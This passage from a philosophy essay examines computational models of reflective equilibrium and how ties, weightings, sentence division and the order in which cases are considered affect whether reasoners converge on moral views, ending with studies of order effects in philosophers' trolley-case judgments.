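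A critic can accept these numbers without being persuaded, first because the small number of end positions is probably due largely to the flawed measure of systematicity, which favours theories with a single principle. Seven sentence pairs allow only 14 such theories, so if most people end with one of them, there can't be many end positions. The extra agreement would then come from a fault in the model rather than a merit of reflective equilibrium.

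Kelly and McGrath would expect the result about individual sentences, and showing it hardly required a simulation. Anyone who starts with one judgment, makes it her theory and accepts what follows from it has a perfect score. So every sentence that is consistent with the arguments belongs to a full equilibrium state for somebody, as David's view about the judge does for him. The simulations also show that the loop leads some people to each of these sentences.

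Freivogel's appeal to further reflection also relies on people learning what others think, which the model's agents never do. Whether this would help is an open question. *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) models communities with different rules and finds it "surprisingly difficult" for a community to settle on a small number of equilibria.

Constructivists can accept conflicting equilibria if they are rare. In Freivogel's simulations, 73 per cent of the pairs with one result each ended in different positions. Many of these differences may be harmless, because one person has an opinion where the other has none. But even among the wider set of results, 69 per cent of the pairs were incompatible. A constructivist who accepts these figures has to say that what is right depends a good deal on the judgments people happen to start with.

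### What random sentences can tell us

But she may not have to accept them for real moral disagreements, because the sentences in these simulations are only symbols, and a computer drew the arguments between them at random. Such structures are good for testing general claims about the method. One structure in which 1,143 starting points lead to 22 results refutes the claim that there must be as many results as starting points. These structures also help to find causes, because a researcher can change one weight, keep everything else the same and see how agreement changes.

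But the percentages don't apply to people. Most people's starting judgments have far more in common than two random lists of sentences, and few people would agree with David that judges may execute the innocent. Since similar starting points tended to lead to similar results, real people might agree more often than Freivogel's pairs. But both members of each pair used the same arguments and weights, whereas real people also disagree about which arguments are valid and how much simplicity matters. Real topics are also larger. Freivogel estimates that Rechnitzer's application of the method to a precautionary principle would need well over a hundred sentences, and he expects more ties, and so more possible results, on topics of that size. Nobody knows whether these differences, taken together, make agreement more or less likely among people than in the simulations.

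Symbols also can't be true or false, wise or cruel. A simulation can therefore measure whether people become more consistent or more alike, but not whether they get closer to being right. Two people may agree perfectly because the procedure has led both to the same mistake. To find out whether the method corrects prejudices, someone would have to test it on a topic where we already know which judgments are prejudices. This is easy for the gambler, because probability theory provides an independent check. On most moral questions, though, a critic could dispute any list of known prejudices, because the list would itself be a set of moral judgments.

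### Citizens with different doctrines

One can make the structures more realistic by arranging the sentences like a real dispute. *Overlapping consensus in pluralist societies* (Lohse 2024) does this for a problem from Rawls's *Political Liberalism* (1993). Rawls thought that free people will always hold different religious and moral doctrines, many of them reasonable, and he asked how they could still agree on basic questions of justice. His answer was an *overlapping consensus*, in which each citizen accepts the same political conception of justice and can justify it from within her own doctrine. Rawls assumed that this works only if the doctrines support the conception. Lohse treats that assumption as a hypothesis because it is demanding. A doctrine might not address constitutions at all, and its followers might accept the conception on its own merits.

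Lohse's model has 17 sentences and their negations. Four sentences are doctrines, twelve are everyday moral judgments, and one is the political conception. Each doctrine is equally likely to imply, contradict or have no bearing on any given everyday judgment. Citizens start with only random everyday judgments and revise by local search, changing one sentence at a time. Lohse chose local search because he wanted conditions that hold for people with limited time and intelligence, not only for supercomputers.

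He then varied how the doctrines relate to the conception. With five possible relations and four doctrines there are 70 combinations, and he ran each with 100 random sets of arguments and ten random starting positions, which makes 70,000 runs. On average, 34.7 per cent of the runs ended with the citizen accepting the conception, but the share varied enormously:

| How a doctrine relates to the conception | Share accepting if no doctrine has this relation | Share accepting if all four have it |
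|---|---|---|
| It implies the conception | 33.5% | 74.5% |
| It has no connection to the conception | 39.4% | 0% |
| It is incompatible with the conception | about 40% | 0% |
| It follows from the conception | 49.8% | 0% |
| Its falsity implies the conception | 10.8% | about 100% |

In the last row, where rejecting a doctrine commits a citizen to the conception, nearly every citizen accepts the conception. Lohse explains that the doctrines usually conflict, so a citizen who accepts one has to reject others. In an average of 885 out of 1,000 runs, citizens rejected more doctrines than they accepted. But Lohse could not think of a real doctrine whose rejection commits someone to a real conception, or of a doctrine that follows from a conception of justice. Among the three realistic relations, only a doctrine's support for the conception makes citizens more likely to accept it, which fits Rawls's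 assumption.

Lohse finds this worrying, since it sets a high standard for a stable society. But the test put neutral doctrines at a disadvantage. None of the twelve everyday judgments is directly connected to the conception, so a citizen whose doctrine doesn't address justice has no reason to accept it. In a real society she would also have opinions about voting rights or fair trials, and a conception of justice might account for them well. Lohse proposes adding such political judgments, and the zero in the second row may well disappear if they are included. He also warns that a high rate of acceptance is not enough for a consensus, and that a structure could produce one by making people give up their different doctrines, which would defeat the purpose.

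Lohse drew the starting judgments in the same way for all 70 combinations in the table, yet acceptance of the conception ranged from none to practically all. In this model, the arguments that connect the sentences influence acceptance more than people's starting judgments do. A mistaken or slanted list of arguments could do as much damage as the prejudiced starting points that critics of the method have concentrated on, and it would affect everyone who used the list.

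### Dropping disputed judgments

Tersman would reduce disagreement by changing which judgments people start with. As Brun and colleagues summarise his proposal, it draws on the debate about *peer disagreement*, over what to do when someone as well informed and careful as you reaches the opposite conclusion. Some philosophers argue for a conciliatory response, such as giving both opinions equal weight. Tersman agrees and infers that a judgment that a peer disputes is not a considered judgment, so a person should not start from it. If everyone leaves out disputed judgments, people are less likely to end with radically different views. In a way, this restores Rawls's 1951 requirement that competent judges agree, which he later gave up.

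There are two ways to resist. Some philosophers hold that a person may stand by her opinion even when a peer disagrees. Tersman thinks this is plausible in some cases, but not when someone is trying to justify her moral views. One can also doubt that people who disagree widely about morality have good evidence that they are peers. If Anna knows little about David except that he would let a judge execute an innocent person, she may reasonably decide that he is not her peer in moral matters. Tersman replies that even people who disagree deeply share some moral principles, and that there are still ways to find out whether someone is a peer.

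He admits that the proposal leaves fewer starting judgments, which makes it more likely that several equilibria fit them equally well. Suppose Anna does accept David as a peer. They disagree about the judge, so both drop that judgment, and David has nothing left to start from. Anna still has her judgments that the bystander at the switch may divert the trolley and that the bystander on the bridge must not push the man. With all three of her judgments and Freivogel's weights, she had a single global optimum. With these two she has three, all scoring 0.994 by hand calculation, so her disagreement with David about the judge has made it uncertain what she should think about the trolley cases. In one optimum she adopts s4 and forbids diverting the trolley, in another she permits diverting it and has no view about the bridge, and in the third she has a view about the bridge and none about the switch.

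The proposal also doesn't resolve the disagreement between Anna and Carla. They agree about the switch, and Carla has no opinion on Anna's other two judgments, so there is no disputed judgment to drop. They start to disagree only when they adjust their views, after Anna finds that a single principle accounts for most of what she believes and Carla finds that she doesn't need one.

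## Several equilibria from one starting point

Once Anna drops the judgment that David disputes, three positions tie for the best score, regardless of anyone else's opinions. So a person can reach different values from the same starting judgments. Sometimes this happens by chance, because two options tie while she is revising. It can also happen because the loop stops before reaching the best position, because she weighs the three goals differently, or because someone has divided the topic into sentences differently.

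### A tie between two moralities

Case C contains the simplest example. Its seven sentences have no particular meaning, so the ones below are invented to fit the arguments Beisbart and colleagues use. Emma starts with s3 to s7, which are fairly ordinary judgments. Her weights are those given for case C above.

| Sentence | Emma at the start | If she picks s1 and s7 | If she picks s2 and s3 |
|---|---|---|---|
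| s1: Always do what helps people most. | no view | accepts | rejects |
| s2: Always keep your promises. | no view | rejects | accepts |
| s3: Give to famine relief and flood relief. | accepts | accepts | no view |
| s4: Miss a promised lunch to drive an injured stranger to hospital. | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| s5: Visit your lonely aunt, as you promised. | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| s6: Repay a rich lender as promised, though the poor need the money more. | accepts | rejects | accepts |
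| s7: Tend a dead friend's roses and burn her diaries, as you promised, though nobody will benefit. | accepts | no view | accepts |

Two theories tie in Emma's first revision. She can combine keeping promises with giving to relief (s2 and s3), or doing what helps people most with keeping her promises to her dead friend (s1 and s7). Each pair accounts for four of her five judgments, so she picks one at random. The remaining steps are deterministic. She soon drops the second principle of the pair she picked, and then the judgment that depended on it. She ends up thinking that she should leave an injured stranger by the road to keep a lunch appointment if she picked the first pair, or that she should always do what helps people most if she picked the second. Both positions are full equilibrium states with a score of 0.992.

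The two equilibria agree only about the aunt and contradict each other on four sentences. They score 0.29 on the similarity measure that Freivogel uses to compare different people. Anna and Carla, who started with different views, ended with a score of 0.25.

Emma's first theory can also determine which equilibrium she reaches, because she keeps her current theory in a tie. If she began with s1 and s7, she would keep them and always end with s1, even if she had no reason for choosing them.

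No choice of weights would favour one principle over the other, because the example is symmetrical. If we swap s1 with s2, s3 with s7 and s4 with s6, the arguments and Emma's starting judgments stay the same. Every position therefore has a mirror image with the same score, so a position can be the unique best only if it is its own mirror image. The only serious candidate keeps all five judgments and uses each as a principle. By hand calculation, it scores best only if account and faithfulness each have more than fifteen times the weight of systematicity. Emma would then have a unique equilibrium, but only because she had practically given up looking for a systematic theory.

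Anna's three-way tie, unlike Emma's, depends on a flaw that *Trivial Endpoints* also mentions, which is that any principle on its own gets full marks for systematicity. If systematicity counted only the consequences that are not themselves principles, the principle about letting five die would win outright. Emma's tie would remain, because s1 and s2 have the same number of consequences.

### How often it happens

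In *General Ensemble Properties*, Freivogel and Cacean report that 62 per cent of the set-ups with squared measures had more than one global optimum, meaning a tie for the best score. The average number of optima was five, with a standard deviation of 14, and the number rose with the weight of systematicity.

The loop reaches only some of these optima, so a person who follows it has fewer possible results. In Freivogel's simulations with pairs of people, 13,621 starting points led to at least one full equilibrium state. Of these, 10,440 led to exactly one, and the other 23 per cent led to several.

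This probably understates the problem, because Freivogel left out every end point that was not a full equilibrium state. In a separate test on the seven sentences of case C, he collected all the end points from 500 random starting points. The starting points with several end points reached full equilibrium states noticeably less often than the others. Counting only full equilibrium states therefore tends to leave out the starting points with the most varied results.

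Freivogel's finding that a single starting point hardly ever leads to every sentence and its negation also offers limited reassurance. Emma's two end states contradict each other on everything except whether she should visit her aunt, give to relief and keep her promises to her dead friend. Because neither end state denies that she should do these three things, her case would not count as an exception to the finding.

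### Different weights, and stopping too soon

Weights matter more when the starting judgments are not symmetrical. Freivogel gives an example with the same seven sentences. Suppose Felix starts with s1, s3, s4 and s7. He already believes that he should always do what helps people most, and two of his judgments follow from this. His belief that he should keep his promises to his dead friend neither follows from his principle nor conflicts with it. He can deal with this belief in three ways:

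| What Felix does about s7 | Which goal suffers | When this is best |
|---|---|---|
| He gives it up | Faithfulness | Faithfulness has the lowest weight |
| He makes it a second principle | Systematicity | Systematicity has the lowest weight |
| He keeps it, but outside his theory | Account | Account has the lowest weight |

By hand calculation, each of these positions falls short by exactly 1/49 of the weight of the goal that is not fully met, and no position falls short by less. The best position is therefore the one that falls short on the goal he cares about least, and if he cares about all three equally, he has three global optima.

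The loop may not take him to the equilibrium with the highest score. Suppose he gives account a weight of 0.5, systematicity 0.3 and faithfulness 0.2. He would score highest, at 0.996, by giving up s7. But in his first revision he adopts both s1 and s7 as principles, because his judgments don't yet include everything that s1 implies and a second omission would lower his score too much. Once he has accepted the consequences, he is stuck at 0.994, since to improve he would have to drop s7 from his theory and his commitments at the same time. By following the rules, he ends up committed to keeping his promises to his dead friend, although he would score higher with no view about them.

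Freivogel proves that if a position is a global optimum under two weightings, it is also a global optimum under every mixture of the two. Felix therefore doesn't need to know his weights exactly, only which of them is lowest. But this holds only for global optima. When the loop involves random choices, the weightings that lead to a given end point can form a region with gaps.

Freivogel also argues that, for a given starting point, any position that can't be improved on one goal without doing worse on another is a global optimum under some weighting of the goals. He only sketches the proof, and the claim fails for some finite sets of positions, but it holds for Felix's three options. Someone who sets the weights can therefore often determine which position is the global optimum.

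It therefore matters who sets the weights. Beisbart and colleagues suggest that one could look for the weights that produce the most plausible results and best match what supporters of the method expect. This is a sensible way to calibrate a tool whose results we can check, but a constructivist cannot do it without giving up her position, because she would be using her opinion of the results to choose the procedure that is supposed to make them correct. Beisbart and colleagues warn that if each person sets her own weights, the method gives little specific advice and may seem arbitrary.

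The scores do not help with this choice. Suppose Emma swaps her weights for account and faithfulness, so that faithfulness has 0.35 and account 0.10. She can then adopt s1 while keeping all five of her starting judgments, even though s1 contradicts the one about the rich lender. Freivogel shows that such a position is a global optimum and scores 0.992, the same as the consistent position she reached with her original weights.

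### Dividing the topic differently

Even with the judgments and weights fixed, the result depends on how someone writes the judgments down. Emma's s7 covers two promises, one about roses and one about diaries. Suppose the pool has a separate sentence for each. Emma accepts both, and s2 implies both. Her opinions are the same as before, but she now has six starting judgments and the pool has eight pairs of sentences. (The example is not Beisbart and colleagues', and the scores are hand calculations from their formulas.)

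If she adopts s2, she still gives up two judgments, about relief and the injured stranger, and scores 0.994. If she adopts s1 and accepts exactly what it implies, she now gives up three, about the lender, the roses and the diaries, and scores 0.986. Keeping one of these judgments outside her theory would raise this only to 0.988, so the tie is gone. The loop also no longer chooses at random, because the best first theory is now s2 and s3, so it always leads her to leave the stranger by the road.

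If someone had divided s3 into famine relief and flood relief instead, s1 would have won for the same reason. Whoever writes the sentences can therefore choose which morality Emma ends up with by how they divide them, without adding or removing any of her opinions.

An obvious repair is to count each of the new sentences as half a judgment. The two positions then tie again at 0.992, but a third scores 0.994. In this position, Emma adopts s1, gives up one of the promises to her dead friend, and keeps the other without any support from her theory. It scores higher because the penalties are squared, so a loss split between account and faithfulness lowers the score less than the same loss concentrated in one of them. The repair also requires someone to decide what counts as a whole judgment, and there is no standard way to divide ordinary moral opinions into units.

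Dividing a judgment doesn't always change the result. In the first trolley example, we could split Anna's view about the bystander at the switch into any number of sentences, and the principle about letting five die would still be her best theory, because no principle in that pool unites the parts.

Adding an unrelated sentence to the pool can change which equilibrium Anna reaches. When she gave account a weight of 0.70, she got stuck at 0.950 and permitted the bystander to divert the trolley. Suppose we add a sentence about tax fraud, which Anna has no view about and which has no logical connection to the trolley cases. Account divides the total penalty by the number of sentence pairs, so a contradiction between her theory and her judgments now lowers her score less. Systematicity doesn't depend on the size of the pool, so a long list of principles lowers her score as much as before. In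 her first revision, the principle about letting five die now scores 0.953, while her list of three judgments scores 0.947. She adopts the principle and ends up forbidding the bystander to divert the trolley.

The problems in this example and in the one about Emma's promises are probably faults of these particular formulas. A modeller could try to design measures that ignore irrelevant sentences and treat equivalent descriptions alike. But any method that counts judgments or principles needs some way to decide what counts as a single judgment or principle.

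### Accepting several answers

Elgin and Rechnitzer share Freivogel's pluralist view that an equilibrium is justified relative to a person's starting judgments, arguments and weights. This view makes the disagreement between Anna and Carla less puzzling, because they started with different judgments.

It doesn't help with Emma, whose two equilibria share all three. If the method only justifies beliefs, having two equilibria may be acceptable. Two scientists can reasonably favour different theories on the same evidence, though at most one is true. Someone who believes in moral facts can say the same about Emma, and advise her not to be too confident about either answer.

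A constructivist can't say that one of the answers is mistaken. If the procedure makes its results correct, then Emma both should and should not miss her lunch to help the stranger. To avoid this contradiction, the constructivist has to make correctness relative to something that differs between the two runs, and only the random pick differs. What Emma ought to do would then depend on chance. It would also be hard to explain why she shouldn't run the procedure again if she dislikes the result.

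### Forcing a single answer

One could instead add requirements until only one equilibrium is left. Freivogel considers lowering the weight of faithfulness further, but doubts that any plausible requirements would guarantee a single answer on realistic topics.

Giving faithfulness no weight makes the problem worse. Freivogel proves that any single principle is then optimal, as long as the person accepts exactly what it implies. With the seven sentences of case C, everyone would have the same fourteen global optima, whatever they thought at the start. Some faithfulness to the starting judgments is needed to narrow down the options.

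Adding strength of conviction is more promising, because it uses a fact about Emma. Most people are surer that they should help an injured stranger than that they should repay a rich lender. If Emma is even slightly surer, s1 gets the higher score and the loop always ends there. A constructivist can reasonably accept this result, since Emma's values are supposed to come from her own convictions.

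But the constructivist also has to accept that a tiny difference in conviction can have large effects. If Emma became slightly surer about the lender than about the stranger, she would exchange one morality for the other and reverse her view on four sentences. Strength of conviction makes exact ties rare, but not near ties, and people can't measure their own convictions precisely. On the constructivist's view, there would be a single correct answer in almost every case, but often no reliable way to find it.

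### Treating the tie as real

A third response is that Emma's values are indeterminate. Her starting judgments favour helping people and keeping promises equally, so there may be no fact about which principle is hers. On this view, only what all the best positions share is correct. Dellsén similarly suggests that a person facing tied theories might accept whatever they all imply.

The constructivist then avoids both the contradiction and the coin toss, but only one of Emma's five initial judgments counts as correct, namely that she should visit her aunt. If Emma made this her whole theory and her only commitment, she would score 0.967, well below the two positions that tie at 0.992. So the constructivist would be relying on the procedure to make values correct while endorsing a position that the procedure ranks below two others. The constructivist could add that exactly one of the two principles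 is right, since this holds in both of the best positions. But no sentence in the pool expresses this, and Emma still wouldn't know which principle to follow.

The indeterminacy could be in Emma's values or in the list of sentences. If it is in her values, it shouldn't disappear when someone writes about the roses and the diaries separately. The constructivist might therefore count as correct only what holds under every reasonable way of dividing the topic. Dividing s7 favours s2 and dividing s3 favours s1, so this again leaves only the visit to the aunt. Emma would still have to decide whether to stop for the stranger, and neither decision would be a mistake.

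## The order in which cases are considered

Emma has all five of her judgments in front of her when she picks her first theory, but people usually think about one case, form a view, and come to the next case weeks or years later, when they already have a principle to defend. If the result depends on which case came first, two people can share every judgment, argument and weight and still end up with different values, even when no tie is broken at random.

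Daniel Bonevac (2004) and Tristram McPherson (2015) are among the critics associated with the worry that where reflection ends depends on the path it takes, or that it never settles. Baumgaertner and Lassiter explain how path dependence could arise between two people who both follow the method correctly. They imagine that Tweedledum and Tweedledee start from the same place and agree about every case until they meet one where their shared principle and intuition conflict. Tweedledee ignores his intuition, while Tweedledum changes his principle. The method allows both responses, but the two now judge new cases by different principles, so a case that troubles one may not trouble the other. Further reflection might remove the difference, or the difference might make some equilibria permanently unreachable. If the two do end up agreeing, it may be because they happened to make similar choices,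 not because the subject allows only one answer.

Reflection can also fail to end. Someone may swing between two positions, or stay undecided and answer every argument with "I can see that but…". The proof that the Beisbart–Betz–Brun loop always stops doesn't rule this out, because it relies on a score that never falls and a fixed list of sentences, which a person who keeps hearing about new cases doesn't have.

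### Why the alternating loop has no order of cases

As it stands, the Beisbart–Betz–Brun model can't show any effect of case order, because the initial commitments form an unordered set and every revision takes the whole pool into account. Even in local search, where only one sentence changes at a time, the agent picks the change that raises the score most, regardless of which sentence was mentioned.

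A modeller could add an order by running the loop in stages. Suppose Anna has the weights from her first trolley example. She considers some of the cases, runs the loop until it stops, and then adds her judgments about the remaining cases to whatever she believes by that time. If a new judgment contradicts something she has come to believe, it replaces it. The combined list becomes her new set of initial commitments. (The example is not Beisbart and colleagues', and the results are hand calculations from their formulas.)

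| Considered first | Theory after the first stage | Added next | Final position |
|---|---|---|---|
| The switch | The bystander may divert the trolley (s2) | The judge and the bridge | She permits diverting the trolley and has no view about the judge or the bridge |
| The judge and the bridge | One must let five die if saving them requires killing someone (s4) | The switch | She forbids diverting the trolley |

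Anna's own judgments about the three cases are the same in both rows. In the first row, she gives up two of them because any single principle gets the maximum score for systematicity. A better measure of systematicity might change that result. But the example shows that the original model has no order effects only because it gives Anna all the cases at once.

### Judging one case at a time

Baumgaertner and Lassiter designed their 2023 model for people who discover cases as they go along, as philosophers do when someone publishes a new thought experiment. In this model, a case is a string of answers to yes/no questions. For lies, the questions might be these:

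1. Is the listener a friend?
2. Does the lie spare the listener's feelings?
3. Does the listener mean no harm?
4. Does the liar gain nothing from it?

Describing each case by the answers to four yes-or-no questions allows 16 cases. Praising a friend's dull wedding speech is YYYY, and lying to a buyer about a car's brakes is NNYN.

A rule consists of a *centre case* and a *tolerance*. The centre case is a clear example of what the rule accepts, and the tolerance is the largest share of answers in which another case can differ from it and still be accepted. If the centre is YYYY and the tolerance is 0.25, the rule accepts YYYY and the four cases that differ from it in one answer. With a tolerance of 0.5 it accepts 11 cases, and with 0.75 it accepts 15.

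An agent starts with a rule and with intuitions about some of the cases. The model records the intuitions as labels, so that each case has the label "accept", "reject" or "no intuition". The agent then takes up the cases one by one. If it has no intuition about a case, or one that agrees with its rule, it sorts the case by the rule. If its intuition conflicts with the rule, it has four options:

- It can suppress the intuition and follow the rule.
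- It can postpone the case.
- It can move the centre case, changing as few answers as possible.
- It can change the tolerance by just enough to fit the intuition.

The agent may not change its rule in a way that would exclude a case it has accepted or admit a case it has rejected. If it can't find a permitted change, it deletes its intuition about the case, puts the case aside, and later sorts it by whatever rule it has by then. The agent therefore considers each case at most twice. It always ends with a rule that agrees with all its verdicts and leaves no case unsorted, which is how Baumgaertner and Lassiter define reflective equilibrium.

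The rules cannot express some very simple moral principles. For example, "A lie is permissible if and only if the listener means harm" covers eight of the 16 cases, but no centre and tolerance can express it, because every rule gives the four questions equal importance. Baumgaertner and Lassiter also consider a version in which some questions matter more than others, but there the ranking guides how agents change their rules.

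### Two lies in two orders

A small example can produce an order effect. Suppose Grace starts with the wedding speech as her centre case and a tolerance of 0.5. When she meets a conflict, she changes her tolerance whenever her earlier verdicts allow it. She has intuitions about only two lies. She thinks she may lie to a man with a knife about where her friend is hiding (NNNY), but must not send a lost tourist the wrong way for no reason (NNYY). The example is not Baumgaertner and Lassiter's, but the results are calculated by hand from their rules.

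Suppose she considers the man with the knife first. The lie to him differs from the wedding speech in three answers, so her rule rejects it. She raises her tolerance to 0.75 and accepts the lie. The lie to the tourist differs in two answers, so her new rule accepts it. To reject it, she would have to lower her tolerance to 0.25, which would exclude the lie to the man with the knife. She has already accepted that lie, so she drops her intuition about the tourist. She ends up accepting 15 of the 16 cases, including the lie about the brakes.

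If she considers the tourist first, her rule permits the lie but she intuitively rejects it, so she lowers her tolerance to 0.25. To keep her intuition that she may lie to the man with the knife, she would then have to raise her tolerance to 0.75, which would permit the lie to the tourist again. She drops her intuition about the man with the knife instead and concludes that she must not lie to him. She ends up accepting only five cases.

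Cases Grace has no opinion about can also affect the result. Suppose she begins with two such cases and, using her original rule, accepts one that differs from the wedding speech in two answers and rejects one that differs in three. These verdicts fix her tolerance at 0.5, so she then has to accept the lie to the tourist and reject the lie to the man with the knife, against her intuitions about both.

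| Final tolerance | Cases accepted | The man with the knife | The tourist | Share of all orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 15 | She may lie | She may lie | 22.5% |
| 0.25 | 5 | She may not lie | She may not lie | 15% |
| 0.5 | 11 | She may not lie | She may lie | 62.5% |

The last column assumes that Grace considers all 16 cases in random order. She can raise her tolerance only if she considers the case of the man with the knife before the three other cases that differ from the centre in three answers, and lower it only if she considers the case of the tourist before the five other cases that differ in two answers. In most orders she does neither, and overrules both of her intuitions in favour of verdicts on cases she had no opinion about.

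A constructivist might again try to count as correct only the judgments that all three results share. In all three, the same five lies are acceptable and one is not, a self-serving lie to a dangerous stranger that doesn't spare his feelings. The results differ on the other ten lies, including both that Grace had an opinion about.

Binding verdicts cause much of the trouble, but without them Grace might never finish. She would raise her tolerance for the man with the knife, lower it for the tourist, return to the first case because her rule now rejected that lie, and so on forever. Baumgaertner and Lassiter acknowledge this kind of trade-off, in which rules that guarantee each person settles make it harder for different people to agree. They add that a sceptic could use such endless loops to argue that people can't reach reflective equilibrium.

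Grace also overlooks a better rule. If she changed one answer in her centre case, from YYYY to YYNY, and kept her tolerance at 0.5, she would accept the wedding speech and the lie to the man with the knife, and reject the lie about the brakes and the lie to the tourist. This rule sorts the four lies as most people would, although its centre case is an odd paradigm, a lie that spares the feelings of a friend who means harm. Grace misses the rule because she only adjusts her tolerance. An agent that changed its centre case instead could satisfy the intuitions about the man with the knife and the tourist in either order, provided it met those two lies before any others. So the order matters here partly because of how Grace responds to conflicts, and someone who looked at both lies before changing anything could avoid the problem.

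### Ten agents and 32 cases

Baumgaertner and Lassiter ran the model with cases of five features, which allows 32 cases. Any case can be the centre of a rule, and each centre has four tolerances at which the rule accepts some cases and rejects others, so 128 non-trivial equilibria are possible. Ten agents worked through the cases without communicating, and the main question was how many different equilibria they reached. Most agents preferred one strategy, either moving the centre or changing the tolerance, though some picked a strategy at random each time. The share of cases that came with intuitions varied from 2 to 100 per cent.

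When the agents started with different rules and shared little else, they reached close to ten different equilibria on average. If each had drawn one of the 128 at random, a hand calculation puts the average at 9.7, so reflection did hardly anything to bring them together. A shared starting rule made a large difference. Averaged over the other settings, the worst result with a shared rule was better than the best result with different rules.

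Even with a shared starting rule, agents diverged more as they had more intuitions, because each intuition can create a conflict that agents can respond to differently. Without intuitions, all ten would sort the cases by the same rule and agree trivially. Agents that moved their centre case diverged more than those that changed their tolerance, because a centre can move in several directions while a tolerance can only go up or down. But changing tolerance sometimes caused a worse problem, because a run of intuitions to reject cases could lower an agent's tolerance so far that it accepted nothing, not even a case identical to its own paradigm.

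A common defence of reflective equilibrium is that people with bad starting judgments should consider more cases. The effect of additional intuitions counts against this defence less than it seems to, because Baumgaertner and Lassiter assigned the intuitions at random in these runs. No rule could satisfy a large number of random intuitions, so an agent with more of them had to discard more.

Baumgaertner and Lassiter therefore tried intuitions with a pattern. For example, agents might have intuitions to accept only cases whose last answer was yes and to reject only cases whose last answer was no. This made agreement more likely when agents had few intuitions, but not when they had intuitions about more than roughly a tenth of the cases. Baumgaertner and Lassiter suggest that additional intuitions add noise that obscures the pattern. Another likely reason is that the rules in their model can't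 express this pattern. Any non-trivial rule that accepts a case ending in yes as its centre also accepts the case that differs from it only in the last answer. An agent with patterned intuitions about all 32 cases would therefore have to discard some of those intuitions, even though a simple principle accounts for them all.

The agents did well at reaching few equilibria when they shared all five of the following:

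- their starting rule
- how often they used each strategy
- a ranking of the features, so that they changed the less important answers first
- the proportion of cases that came with intuitions
- the order in which they considered the cases

Agents that chose their strategies at random did worst even under these conditions. Baumgaertner and Lassiter think it very unlikely that real people would share so much. They also argue that their other simplifications favour the method, so real people should find it harder to agree than their agents do. This argument is sound when applied to whether each person settles, since an agent that can consider each case at most twice is bound to finish. It is doubtful when applied to agreement between people. Binding verdicts help agents to finish, but they also preserve the effects of the order in which cases happened to come up, and people who could reconsider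 might agree more often.

The simulations don't quite isolate the effect of order. In an appendix, Baumgaertner and Lassiter compare agents whose starting rules are the same or different and who consider cases in the same or different orders. They measure how often the agents' final rules overlap substantially, a standard that allows up to two different answers on centre cases. Substantial overlap was most common when agents shared both the starting rule and the order, but even then most final rules did not meet the standard. Sharing the starting rule had a larger effect than sharing the order.

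This comparison shows that order contributes to disagreement, but it doesn't show how much one person's view would change if she met the same cases in a different order. Differences in strategy and random choices also separated the agents. Baumgaertner and Lassiter note that a little randomness in strategy is enough to make agents diverge even when they all see the cases in the same order. A cleaner test would vary only the order, giving every agent the same rule, the same intuitions and the same fixed strategy with no random choices, as in Grace's example. Her results show that order alone can change most of a person's verdicts, but they come from one pair of intuitions chosen to cause trouble, and nobody knows how typical the results are.

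### Hearing other people's verdicts

Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspected that it would help if agents talked to each other, as real people do. In a later model, their agents announce each verdict to their neighbours in a network. According to Brun and colleagues' summary of the model, the verdict then serves as a precedent, which mainly breaks ties. If an agent's intuition about a case conflicts with its rule, the agent tries to change whichever of the two disagrees with the neighbour's verdict, but it can't go against verdicts it has already reached.

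*Precedent and Interpersonal Convergence in the Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, a conference abstract about the model, compares four networks of agents: one with no connections, a ring in which each agent is connected to the two beside it, one in which each agent is connected to four others, and one in which all agents are connected to each other. The agents were more likely to agree on a single rule when they had more connections, but agreement was not guaranteed.

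The seven agents in this model start from random centre cases and look for a rule that Baumgaertner and Lassiter chose beforehand. All the agents' intuitions fit this rule. When only the three intuitions needed to identify the rule were available, the largest group to find it had fewer than two members on average. When intuitions about all 32 cases were available, the largest group had about four. The connections made practically no difference if every agent had all 32 intuitions, since the largest group then found the rule anyway. They helped most when the agents had some useful information but not all of it.

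Brun and colleagues see the results as promising evidence that different people can reach agreement through reflective equilibrium. Whether such agreement would justify anything depends on how it comes about. Suppose Henry starts with the same rule and intuitions as Grace, and hears her verdicts on both lies before he considers any cases himself. (This example combines the precedent rule with the earlier model, and is again calculated by hand.) If Grace considered the man with the knife first, she tells Henry that she accepts that lie. Her verdict fits his intuition but conflicts with his rule, so he raises his tolerance to 0.75. She then tells him that she also accepts the lie to the tourist. His new rule allows that lie, so he drops his intuition against it. He ends up accepting the same 15 cases as Grace. If she had considered the tourist first, he would have ended up accepting the same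 five cases as her.

Grace and Henry therefore always agree, but Henry's agreement adds almost no evidence that Grace is right, because he would have agreed with her even if she were wrong. For someone who believes in moral facts, two people independently reaching the same view is some evidence for it. In the simulations, communication helped agents find the correct rule, but only because their intuitions pointed to it from the start. A community whose intuitions pointed to a bad rule could presumably use the same network to find that rule.

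Agreement can still be valuable for other reasons. Baumgaertner and Lassiter compare their precedents with those of the courts, where judges must keep their rulings as consistent with earlier ones as they reasonably can. People can plan better if they know how a court will decide, even when a different decision would have been just as good. This is a reason to follow a settled rule, but it doesn't suggest that the first judge decided correctly. Baumgaertner and Lassiter admit that such agreement has the drawback of being historically contingent, since the same people could have agreed on something else. A constructivist who accepts whatever a community's procedure produces would then have to accept that what is right depends on who spoke first.

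### Order effects in philosophers

People judge trolley cases differently depending on the order in which they read them. Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested whether philosophers do too, since they have more practice than most people in reflecting on such cases. Their Switch and Push scenarios correspond to Anna's cases of the bystander at the switch and the bystander on the bridge, with a runaway boxcar in place of the trolley. Most people think pushing is worse than switching.

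*Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman, 2012) reports order effects of similar size in professional philosophers and two comparison groups. Among the philosophers, 54 per cent rated the two actions as equally good or bad when they read Switch first, compared with 73 per cent when they read Push first. This happens because people are more certain about Push. Those who read it first condemn it and then judge Switch nearly as harshly, while those who read Switch first tend to approve of it but still condemn Push.

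Schwitzgebel and Cushman repeated the test in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015) with new participants, 497 with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. The participants rated each action from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). The average rating for Switch was 3.2 when people read it first and 4.2 when they read it second, which moved it from the good side of the scale to the bad side. The average for Push hardly changed, from 5.5 to 5.2. When Switch came first, 24 per cent of participants rated the two actions as equivalent, compared with 45 per cent when Push came first. At least a fifth of the participants would therefore have judged differently whether the two were equivalent if they had read the scenarios in the other order.

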